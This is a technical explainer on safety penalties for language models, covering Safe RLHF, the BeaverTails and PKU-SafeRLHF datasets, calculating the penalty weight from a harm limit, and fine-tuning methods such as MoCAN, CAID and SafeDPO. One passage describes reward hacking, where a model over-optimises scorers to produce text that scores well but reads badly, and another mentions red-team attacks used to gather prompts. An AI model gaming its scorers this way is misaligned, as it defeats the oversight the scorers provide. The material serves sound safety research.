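# Inference-time and fine-tuned safety penalties for harmful language model outputs

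## Helpfulness, harmfulness and the penalty between them

To apply a safety penalty, a developer scores each answer that a language model might give for helpfulness and harmfulness, then subtracts some multiple of the harmfulness score from the helpfulness score. Developers do this because being helpful often conflicts with avoiding harm, since the most complete answer to a dangerous question tends to be the most dangerous one.

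Developers can apply the penalty through fine-tuning or at inference, when the finished model runs. Fine-tuning trains the model further until its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) favour answers with a high combined score. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and uses the combined score to steer or select the text the model generates.

### One request, two answers

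*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of answers to show why one ranking is not enough. A user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. Answer A refuses because the request is illegal, while answer B takes the request at face value and sets out what it requires, starting with careful planning. B correctly ranks higher on helpfulness, because it is more complete, better structured and does what the user asked, but A correctly ranks higher on harmlessness.

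*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines helpfulness narrowly, as how well a response addresses the prompt, judged only on quality, clarity and relevance. By that definition, an accurate recipe for methamphetamine can be both helpful and extremely harmful. The definition keeps harm out of the helpfulness ranking so that harm is counted only once in the final sum.

An alternative to ranking helpfulness and safety separately is to ask annotators which answer is better overall. Each annotator must then decide how much harm outweighs how much help, and they decide differently. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on overall rankings, compared with 69.00% on separate helpfulness rankings and 66.53% on separate safety rankings. The gain in agreement is modest. The larger advantage of separate rankings here is that the weight given to harm relative to help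 can be changed later, whereas an overall ranking fixes that weight unless new data is collected.

### Turning rankings into scores

The reference model is the language model before anyone applies a safety penalty. Dai and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, which leaves room for improvement. The reference model is usually written as π_ref(y | x), the probability that it produces response y to prompt x.

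Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. To turn these comparisons into scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

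A gap of zero means even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser), averaged over the data. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points higher than the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

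The scorer is a modified language model. Dai and colleagues replaced the final layer of LLaMA-7B with one that outputs a single number. Trained on the helpfulness rankings, this becomes the reward model r(x, y). The cost model c(x, y) starts from the same architecture but is trained on the harm rankings, with the more harmful response treated as the "winner", so a higher cost means more harm. In the first round of their experiments, the reward model matched the annotators' choice in 78.13% of test pairs and the cost model in 74.47%. These accuracies are respectable given how often annotators disagree with each other, but each model still misordered more than a fifth of the pairs.

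### The data

BeaverTails is one of two public datasets from overlapping teams at Peking University that recur throughout this subject. To build it, Ji and colleagues had Alpaca-7B answer questions that earlier researchers had written to provoke bad behaviour. Annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse. A pair is labelled "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. Because the label covers the question and answer together, a pair with a harmful question can be safe if the answer defuses it. Annotators then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, always placing safe responses above unsafe ones on harmlessness.

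The larger release of BeaverTails has 99,734 distinct pairs with a little over three labels each on average, for a total of 333,963 labelled pairs. It also has 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of the harmlessness rankings, where chance agreement would be 50%. The safe-or-unsafe labels are therefore much more reliable than the rankings.

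The successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), contains 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference comparisons, annotated jointly by people and AI systems. It keeps the separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and adds an overall ranking for comparison. It uses 19 harm categories, compared with 14 in BeaverTails and in the data for the Safe RLHF paper. The project's release notes, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, date the wider list to version 1.0 in June 2024. The dataset also grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. These grades are used to train a separate moderation model but do not appear in the cost model's loss, so severity affects the cost model only to the extent that the rankings reflect it.

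### Where the cost model gets its zero

Bradley-Terry training makes it hard to set a limit on harm because its loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out. A cost of −3 is meaningful only relative to the costs of other responses to the same prompt, so a developer can't use it alone to judge whether a response is safe. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises an extra calibration step before using such scores to decide what is safe enough to let through.

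Dai and colleagues build the calibration into the training. They give each response a sign s, which is +1 if annotators labelled it harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless, and add a classification term to the loss. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, the loss becomes:

−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂))

The first part is the ordinary comparison. The other two parts lower the loss when the model gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless responses a negative one. A harmful response with a cost of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and the same response with a cost of −3 adds about 3.05. Dai and colleagues show that this is still a Bradley-Terry model by imagining a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with its cost fixed at zero. Each safety label is then a comparison between a real response and the imaginary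 one.

Without the term, a cost model trained on the first round of data predicted 69.5% of the rankings correctly but only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than guessing, and the costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. Adding the term raised label accuracy in that round to 95.62% and also improved ranking accuracy. The later rounds were harder, with label accuracy around 85%. In the PKU-SafeRLHF work, Ji and colleagues asked annotators to grade the safety of responses and found that a cost of zero fell at the grade that people treated as the boundary between unsafe and safe.

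The meaning of zero is less clear in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the paper that compares fine-tuning and inference-time methods most directly. In it, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues present LARA, which sets the size of the penalty from a limit on average cost. They describe their cost model as trained with the standard Bradley-Terry objective and don't mention the classification term, but they build on the Safe RLHF code, which may well have supplied it. They limit average cost to −4 for a model from Meta's Llama family and 0.8 for one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Meeting the Qwen limit is not evidence that the typical answer is safe, whether or not the term was used. Without the term, the cost scale has no fixed zero, and with it, a limit of 0.8 allows the average answer to be on the harmful side of zero.

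### The combined score

With both scorers in hand, the penalty is simple to write down. The combined score of a response is

r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

where λ, the penalty weight, is a number that is zero or greater. It acts as an exchange rate: how many points of reward one point of cost cancels.

To illustrate the effect of the penalty weight λ with invented numbers, suppose that the full answer to the would-be serial killer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 5, and that the refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. The combined scores are 3 − 5λ for the full answer and −1 + 4λ for the refusal. At λ = 0.2 the full answer scores higher, 2.0 to −0.2. At λ = 1 the refusal scores higher, 3 to −2. The order flips at λ = 4/9. A reply that declines and suggests talking to a mental health professional, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −4, beats the flat refusal at every λ because it is more helpful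 and no more harmful. So a penalty doesn't have to produce curt refusals, though it does when the model has nothing better to offer or when the scorers rate the two replies the same.

At this stage, the arbitrary zero of the cost scale does not affect how responses are ranked. For a given λ, adding the same amount to every cost for a prompt shifts all of that prompt's combined scores equally, so only differences in cost affect the order. The zero starts to matter when somebody chooses λ based on a level of harm.

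There is a further charge in nearly all of these methods. Reward and cost models are reliable, at best, on text like the text they learned from, and a model that pursues their scores too hard will find responses that score well and read badly. Dai and colleagues warn that continued training against the same scorers easily leads to this, which the field calls reward hacking. The standard protection is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The full objective for a new model π is to maximise the average of

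r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

over prompts and over the new model's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. If the new model is ten times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the logarithm is about 2.3, and at β = 0.1, the value in the Safe RLHF experiments, that response loses 0.23 points. The two charges do different jobs: λ makes harm expensive, and β makes any departure from the reference model expensive, whether it is toward safety or away from it.

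### A price, a limit and a block

Three devices for controlling harm are easy to confuse, since all of them can use the same cost model.

A penalty lowers the score of a harmful response but does not rule it out. The response can still score highest if its reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

The constraint usually requires the mean cost over prompts and responses not to exceed a limit τ, so individual responses can still exceed it. For example, nineteen responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 have a mean cost of −4. Together they satisfy a limit of −4, although the response with a cost of 15 is plainly harmful.

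A filter scores each text for harm and blocks it if the score passes a threshold, however helpful the text is. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, flags text when its score in any harm category exceeds a preset value. Ji and colleagues favour a filter that judges question and answer together, since the system can then discard a bad answer and sample another instead of refusing to answer. Filters can miss harmful text and wrongly flag safe text. In the PKU-SafeRLHF tests, OpenAI's filter caught 5% of the unsafe question-answer pairs and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe ones, while the moderation model of Ji and colleagues caught 94% and wrongly flagged 7.65%. Their model had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same dataset.

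In the Safe RLHF paper, Dai and colleagues first require every response to have a cost of zero or less, as a filter would. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training they use, cannot easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they limit the average cost instead, to zero in the first round and to a stricter −3 in the next two. They then convert the limit into a penalty whose weight, λ, adjusts during training. The conversion works because, under fairly mild conditions, there is a value of λ at which the best model under the penalty just meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues call that value a "shadow price for harmfulness", a term borrowed from economics, because it measures how much the objective would improve if the designer allowed one more unit of average cost.

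A designer who has the right λ still has to decide whether to apply the penalty through fine-tuning or at inference time. Dai and colleagues put the upfront cost of fine-tuning at about $120,000 for training equipment and about $70,000 for annotation, and changing the limit on harm can mean training again. An inference-time method needs the same annotations to build the same two scorers, but it leaves the model unchanged and requires extra computation for every answer. The two methods can be compared by how much helpfulness each gives for a given amount of harm when both use the same r, c and λ, and by how much each loses when λ is wrong, since any real estimate will be somewhat off.

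## Calculating the penalty weight from a limit on harm

A designer with a reward model, a cost model and a limit τ on average cost still needs a value for λ. The designer can try a value, measure the average cost and adjust λ. Dai and colleagues automate this during fine-tuning by raising λ while the model's recent average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average is below. The drawback is that every change in λ changes which answers score best, so the training objective keeps changing.

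A designer can also calculate λ in advance, from the two scorers and a sample of the reference model's own responses. Huang, Li and colleagues worked out this calculation for fine-tuning in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). Chittepu and colleagues derive the same function for a single cost limit, without citing the earlier paper, and their method, LARA, uses the resulting λ to steer a frozen model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) had already applied the idea to text generation. Its method, SITAlign, approximates a new λ for every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes. LARA adds a λ that a designer calculates once, on a small set of prompts, and then plugs into an existing inference-time method.

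### From a limit to a single number

In this literature a policy, π, is a model viewed as a set of probabilities: for each prompt, how likely each response is. Write E[·] for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses. The designer wants to

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ τ

The first step moves the limit into the objective. The policy pays λ for every point by which its average cost exceeds τ, and earns λ for every point below. This gives the Lagrangian, the standard tool for optimising under a constraint:

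L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref) − λ · (E[c] − τ)

We can rearrange this as E[r − λc] − β · KL(π, π_ref) + λτ. The expectation is now over the combined score r − λc, and the term λτ doesn't depend on the policy.

For a fixed λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. For a policy within the limit, the extra term in L is zero or positive, so g(λ) is at least as high as the best objective achievable within the limit. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on that best objective, and the lowest bound is the most informative. Unlike in many optimisation problems, the lowest bound here equals the best objective, provided that at least one policy has an average cost strictly below τ, because the objective is concave in the response probabilities and the average cost is linear in them. The designer can therefore minimise g over the single number λ instead of searching over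 all policies.

For that to help, g needs a usable formula. The policy that maximises L for a fixed λ turns out to be the tilted policy, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the combined score and then rescales them:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's responses to prompt x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of this formula and substitute it into the definition of the KL divergence. For any policy π and any single prompt,

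E[r − λc] − β · KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π_λ)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So the left-hand side can never exceed β log Z(x), and only the tilted policy reaches that value. Averaging over prompts and restoring the λτ term gives the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log Z(x)] + λτ

Huang and colleagues derive the same expression from a 1983 formula of Donsker and Varadhan. They also point out that Z(x) is an average over responses from the existing reference model, so the designer can sample and score those responses once and reuse the scores for any λ, τ or β.

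What remains is to find the bottom of g. Differentiating log Z(x) with respect to λ gives −1/β times the average cost under the tilted policy, so

g′(λ) = τ − (average cost under π_λ)

The slope of g is zero exactly where the tilted policy's average cost equals the limit. Differentiating again gives

g″(λ) = (variance of cost under π_λ) / β

where the variance is among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A variance can't be negative, so the slope of g never falls as λ rises, which means that the average cost never rises.

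This is enough to find λ* by binary search. If the average cost at λ = 0 already meets the limit, λ* is 0 and no penalty is needed. Otherwise the designer chooses an upper end Λ for the search and tests the midpoint. λ* is in the upper half of the interval if the cost there is above τ, and in the lower half if it is below. Twenty steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. Huang and colleagues use gradient descent instead because they allow several safety limits at once, each with its own weight, and a set of weights has no single midpoint.

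A penalty has no effect on a prompt if every response the model might give is equally harmful. The variance in the formula is then zero, so no λ will change the expected harm.

### An example with three responses

This example uses one prompt, β = 1, and a reference model that is equally likely to give any of three responses. The full harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, a careful partial answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0, the exponentials of the rewards are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁻¹ = 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives the tilted probabilities. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ.

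| Policy | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Tilted, λ = 0 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| Tilted, λ = 0.447 | 0.370 | 0.520 | 0.110 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| Tilted, λ = 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.547 | 0.122 | −0.13 | 1.09 |
| Tilted, λ = 1 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | −0.97 | 0.60 |
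| Tilted, λ = 2 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.498 | −1.49 | 0.01 |

Let the limit be τ = 0. The reference model already meets it, with an average cost of −0.33. Optimising for helpfulness more than doubles the probability of the harmful answer and raises the average cost to 1.08, above the limit.

Binary search between 0 and 2 starts at λ = 1, where the cost is −0.97. This is below the limit, so λ* must be smaller. At 0.5 the cost is −0.13, still below the limit. At 0.25 it is 0.50 and at 0.375 it is 0.18, both too high. The search converges to about 0.447, where the average reward is 1.15, down from 1.64 without a penalty. The full objective, which includes the KL penalty, drops less, from 1.25 to 1.00, because the penalised policy happens to be closer to the reference model than the unpenalised one.

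Relaxing the limit from 0 to 0.1 raises the best achievable objective by about 0.04, or roughly 0.1λ*, as expected if λ* is the limit's shadow price.

The limit applies only to average harm. At λ*, the policy meets it but still gives the full harmful answer 37% of the time, slightly more often than the reference model does. A designer who finds this rate unacceptable needs a lower τ.

As the limit on average cost gets lower, each further reduction requires a larger increase in λ. At λ* the variance of cost is about 2.4, so raising λ by 0.1 lowers the average cost by about 0.24. At λ = 2 the variance is only 0.29, and the same increase lowers the average by about 0.03. Lowering the average to −1.9 requires a λ of about 4.2, and lowering it to −1.99 requires about 6.6. No finite λ brings the average to −2, because the model would have to refuse every time, and an average below −2 is impossible.

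### Calibrating on a real model

Real prompts have far too many possible responses to enumerate, so Z(x) has to be estimated from a sample. Chittepu and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails training data, generated 20 responses to each with the reference model, and scored all 40,000 for reward and cost. For each candidate λ, they replace Z(x) with the average over a prompt's 20 responses, and they use binary search to find the λ that meets the limit on harm.

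Chittepu and colleagues then allow for the chance that the calibration prompts are unrepresentative. They calculate λ on 10,000 bootstrap resamples, which takes about two minutes, and keep the 97.5th percentile. Each resample is a new dataset of the same size, drawn from the original with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They deliberately err towards a high λ, accepting some loss of helpfulness, because a λ that is too low would break the limit on harm. They present this as a practical heuristic that their theory doesn't cover. The method gave a λ* of about 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen.

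λ* depends on β, but the paper does not state which β it used in the calibration, so anyone repeating the calibration would have to guess the value. In the three-response example, cutting β from 1 to 0.1 lowers λ* from about 0.45 to about 0.36.

To show how λ* changes with the limit, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the calibration at a series of limits for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. For each λ*, they measured the average cost under Best-of-20, which samples 20 responses and returns the one with the highest combined score.

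| Limit τ | Calibrated λ* | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | none |

Limits of −2 and −3 need no penalty, because choosing the most helpful of 20 responses already gives an average cost of −3.503. Below that, λ* rises slowly and then very steeply. Tightening the limit from −4 to −4.25 adds about 1 to λ*, and tightening it to −4.5 adds nearly 16 more. At a weight of 17, the reward affects the choice only between responses of almost equal cost. The three-response example shows the same pattern. As λ grows, the tilted policy concentrates on the safest responses available, the variance of cost shrinks, and each further reduction in cost requires a much larger weight.

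With 20 responses per prompt, even an enormous λ can only select the lowest-cost response in each set. The entry for −5 is "infeasible" because the average of those minimum costs is above −5. A larger sample would include some safer responses and might make −5 feasible.

The calibration keeps the measured cost below every feasible limit, by 0.13 to 0.14 for limits from −3.5 to −4.25. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ* as the smallest weight that meets the limit, but their sweep shows that this is only approximately right. The average cost is −3.887 at λ = 0.266 and −4.131 at λ = 0.605, so a λ of roughly 0.4 would probably have been enough for the limit of −4. At a limit of −3.5, the calibration returned λ = 0.066, although λ = 0 would have met the limit by 0.003. Some of this excess is the intended effect of taking the 97.5th percentile, but it is hard to tell how much because the paper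 reports only that cautious value and not the central estimate.

### How many samples are enough

Chittepu and colleagues prove that their estimate, before the bootstrap adjustment, approaches the true λ* as the samples grow. Let N be the number of prompts and K the number of responses per prompt, and suppose that rewards never exceed R in absolute value and costs never exceed C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in λ is at most ε/μ. Here μ is a lower bound on g″ over the search interval, so a flatter g means a less certain λ. The quantity ε bounds the error in the slope of g and has three parts:

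- **Prompt error:** 2C · √(2 log(2(N + 1)/δ) / N). This comes from using N prompts in place of the whole population of prompts.
- **Grid error:** C²Λ / (βN). The proof checks the slope at evenly spaced values of λ, and this term covers the gaps between them.
- **Response error:** (C/√K) · (q + q²/2), where q = exp(2(R + ΛC)/β). This comes from replacing the exact Z(x) with an average over K responses.

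The exponential in q makes the response error very large, even for modest scores like those in the three-response example, where R and C are both 2. If we search up to Λ = 2 with β = 1 and δ = 0.05, using 2,000 prompts and 20 responses to each, the prompt error is about 0.43, the grid error is 0.004, and the response error is about 5.9 billion. Every cost lies between −2 and 2, so an estimate of average cost can't be wrong by more than 4, and the bound is uninformative. Reducing the response error to 0.1 would take about 7 × 10²² responses per prompt.

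The number is so large because the proof divides by the estimated Z(x) and has to allow for the smallest possible Z(x) together with the largest possible exponentials in the numerator. Real samples come nowhere near that combination. The number also grows with Λ, and a search that reaches a λ of 17.373, as in the Llama sweep, puts q above 10⁶⁸ at β = 1. So the theorem establishes that the method converges, but it doesn't show that 20 responses are enough.

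Experiments are a better guide here. Huang and colleagues recalculated λ* for Alpaca-7B with different amounts of data. With 128 responses per prompt, the estimate settled at around 600 prompts. With 1,000 prompts and fewer than about 100 responses each, the estimate was too high, especially for strict limits. They conclude that designers should worry more about the number of responses per prompt than the number of prompts.

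The error goes in that direction because a small sample understates how much a given λ reduces harm, so the search selects a larger λ. With one response per prompt, reweighting cannot lower the average harm at any λ. With a few responses, the estimate can shift weight only to the safest of them, while the true tilted policy can also draw on safer responses that the sample missed.

LARA's 20 responses per prompt are few by this standard, and resampling the prompts does not remove the bias, because each prompt keeps the same 20 responses. The bias may matter little when the deployed system is Best-of-20, which also chooses from only 20 responses. Chittepu and colleagues advise sampling at least as many responses during deployment as in calibration. The bias matters more if a designer wants to use the same λ for fine-tuning, because the trained model is not confined to 20 samples and could end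 up more cautious than the limit requires.

### What a limit of −4 or 0.8 means

None of this helps to choose τ. Chittepu and colleagues picked −4 for Llama because its reference model already had a low average cost, and 0.8 for Qwen because it needed a more permissive limit. Each limit was therefore based on the model's existing performance, not on a common standard of harm. That is a sensible way to test whether calibration works, but for deployment the acceptable level of harm would have to be decided first.

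The limits are also hard to interpret because the zero of LARA's cost scale may be arbitrary. If it is, and the Llama and Qwen experiments used separately trained cost models, Llama's limit of −4 can't be meaningfully compared with Qwen's limit of 0.8. If both experiments used the same cost model, Qwen's limit was 4.8 points looser, which is a very large difference on a Bradley-Terry scale.

Differences in cost don't depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point, and they make the Llama result look more modest. The penalty at τ = −4 lowered the average cost of Best-of-20 by 0.63, from −3.503 to −4.131. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses to the same prompt differ by that much, annotators would pick the lower-cost one as safer about 65% of the time.

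Huang and colleagues require the new model's average safety score to beat the reference model's by a margin b. Adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt raises both averages equally, so the margin does not change. For a fixed scorer and a fixed set of prompts, this requirement is equivalent to a limit τ on average cost, where τ is the reference model's average cost minus b. But a designer can interpret b, unlike τ, as an improvement over a known model. Meeting the margin still does not show that the new model is safe enough, since a model can be much less harmful than a very harmful reference model and still be harmful.

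Setting an absolute limit requires outside evidence about what the scores mean. Dai and colleagues use safety labels to fix the zero of their cost model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* gets similar evidence for a scorer trained by others. It used Zephyr-7B-β, an open model, to generate 20 responses per prompt on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A public reward model scored the responses for harmlessness, with higher scores meaning safer, and GPT-4 judged whether responses in each of six score bands were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the paper set the threshold at −12.

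The check requires few resources and could also be used with LARA's cost models. However, it relies on GPT-4's judgement of what is harmless, and the 90% figure describes individual responses above the threshold. A policy with an average score of −12 could have half its responses well below that level, so its average would need to be some way above −12 for the figure to apply to most of its responses.

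### From the ideal policy to a trained model

The derivation assumes that the designer can obtain any policy, including the exact tilted policy. A trained network can only approximate it, and the evidence is mixed on how much this matters. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each to calculate λ for eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4, then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B once for each λ. Safety improved by about as much as predicted, and the models nearly met their margins.

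*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tests the same one-shot method on the same model with the same scorers, at margins from 3 to 9. This time the trained models tended to fall short of the small margins and overshoot the large ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between all conceivable policies and those that a network's weights can produce. They show that the resulting error in the constraint is at most proportional to the square root of that difference, so a sufficiently flexible network should come close to the limit, though the difference is hard to measure for a real model. They therefore treat the calculated λ as a starting point and correct it between rounds of training, using the trained model's responses.

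## Fine-tuning methods that build in the safety penalty

The calculated λ* applies to an ideal policy, which a trained network only approximates, so developers who fine-tune a model have to decide how far to rely on the calculation. They can let λ change during training, fix it in advance, or replace it with an outright ban on unsafe answers.

### Safe RLHF and the moving penalty

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues first released in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024, uses a moving penalty, an idea it takes from earlier work on constrained reinforcement learning. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model against a reward learned from people's rankings. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a limit, and training then pulls one expression in two directions:

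−E[r] + λ · (E[c] − τ)

Training updates the model to lower this expression and updates λ to raise it, so λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In each training step, the model answers a batch of prompts and the two scorers grade the answers. The cost grades feed a moving average, which determines the next λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − τ)

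Here α is a learning rate. In the second round of experiments, α was 0.04, the starting λ was 0.5 and the limit was −3. An average cost of −1 would exceed that limit by 2 and raise λ from 0.5 to 0.52. At λ = 5, the same excess would raise it to about 7.5, because the step grows with λ. The logarithm keeps λ above zero, so the penalty can shrink but never disappears completely.

The new λ then sets the mix of reward and cost in the next model update. Reward gets a share of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a share of λ/(1 + λ), so the shares are equal at λ = 1, while at λ = 4 reward gets 20% and cost 80%. Dai and colleagues make the update with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model can change in one step.

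Because of these shares, a λ from Safe RLHF is hard to compare with a λ from other methods. The KL penalty keeps its full strength β while the combined score shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ, so training in effect maximises the average of

(r − λc) / (1 + λ) − β · log(π / π_ref)

As λ grows, the score approaches −c. In the three-response example with β = 1, the average cost therefore never falls below about −1.68, however large λ is, whereas the standard tilted policy reaches −1.9 at a λ of about 4.2. This floor hardly matters at β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments. But a developer who used λ* from the dual function in this loss would still get a different policy from the one the calculation assumed.

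Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds. In each round they collected new labels, trained new scorers and used the previous round's model as the reference. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses. Both responses were unsafe in 44% of the labelled pairs in the first round and 6% in the third, although the mix of prompts had changed too.

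On a separate set of evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Helpfulness also improved, as measured by Elo ratings, which convert wins in head-to-head comparisons into points. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness with human judges, and 245 and 268 with GPT-4 as the judge. Under the usual Elo formula, the human ratings imply that the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

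These gains are large, but Alpaca-7B left a lot of room for improvement. The data, the scorers and the model all changed between rounds, so the results support the whole procedure but don't isolate the effect of varying λ. In the third round, the model was already fairly safe, and training mainly raised its reward while keeping most responses harmless, as one would hope.

### Training once on a precomputed λ

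In Safe RLHF, the model and λ may never settle. Ideally, each update to λ would use the average cost of the best model for the current λ, but the trainer can only measure the cost of a model that is still adjusting to the last change. Suppose, as a toy example, that one player changes x to lower the product xλ while another changes λ to raise it. The solution is x = λ = 0. But if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, x and λ spiral away from the solution, with their distance from it growing by about 0.5% per step.

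A KL penalty damps this motion, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the policy still failed to converge. Dai and colleagues' practical remedy is to compare models from different points in the same training run and keep the best one.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing λ before training starts. Their method MoCAN takes λ* from the dual function and then fine-tunes the model once, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO rests on a rearrangement of the tilted-policy formula. If a model π is the tilted policy for some score, then

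score(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for any two responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

This trains the model directly on pairs of responses, with no reinforcement learning.

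MoCAN generates its own preference labels. It computes r − λ*c for both responses in a pair and samples the winner using Bradley-Terry probabilities. In the three-response example, at λ = 0.447, the full harmful answer scores 1.11 and the refusal −0.11, so the harmful answer has a 77% chance of winning. At λ = 1, its chance is 27%. λ therefore affects the model's weights only through these labels.

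PeCAN, the companion method, is for developers who have rankings but no scorers. It replaces the two scorers with two extra DPO training runs, which train one copy of the model on the helpfulness rankings and another on the safety rankings. Each copy's log-probabilities relative to the reference model can serve as scores, by the rearranged formula. PeCAN uses those scores to calculate λ*, labels the pairs and trains a final model.

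Huang and colleagues found that MoCAN gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among the methods they compared, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, retrained MoCAN and PeCAN with the public code and got much weaker results. They measured the harmless ratio, here the share of responses with a cost of zero or less, using a different cost model from the one used to train MoCAN. MoCAN's highest ratio was 49.75%, at λ = 2. PeCAN reached 90.63% at λ = 3.2, but was little more helpful than their baseline model.

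Kim and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and a larger λ might have made MoCAN safer. Still, their result is a reason to be cautious about MoCAN's success in meeting its safety margins. Huang and colleagues checked the margins with the same cost model that they had used to set λ and label the training pairs, and a model that does well with one scorer may not do well with another.

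Zhang and colleagues correct the precomputed λ with a method called CAID. It trains the model by DPO under the current λ, samples 64 responses from the trained model for each of 600 prompts, and measures how much safer they are than the reference model's. CAID then raises λ if the improvement falls short of the required margin and lowers it, though never below zero, if the improvement exceeds the margin. The main change from Safe RLHF is that CAID updates λ only after a full pass of training, when the model has had time to adapt.

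This should converge because the dual function is convex in λ, however irregular the network is. For any one model, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. The dual function takes the highest of these lines at each λ, and the maximum of straight lines is always convex. Small enough downhill steps in λ therefore lead to the minimum, provided each round of training finds the best model for its λ. In the experiments, each round is a single pass through the data, so this condition holds only roughly.

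When Zhang and colleagues gave CAID and the one-shot method the same number of passes, CAID came closer to the required margins across the range from 3 to 9 and was more helpful at a given level of safety. Each correction requires 38,400 extra responses. The main comparison again used the scorers from training, so it is better evidence that CAID meets a numerical target than that people would find its answers safer.

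### SafeDPO and the hard constraint

Because a limit on average cost allows some unsafe responses, Kim and colleagues return to the stricter rule that every response must have a cost of zero or less. They set the reward of an unsafe response to minus infinity. The ideal policy then never gives an unsafe response and samples safe ones with probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β).

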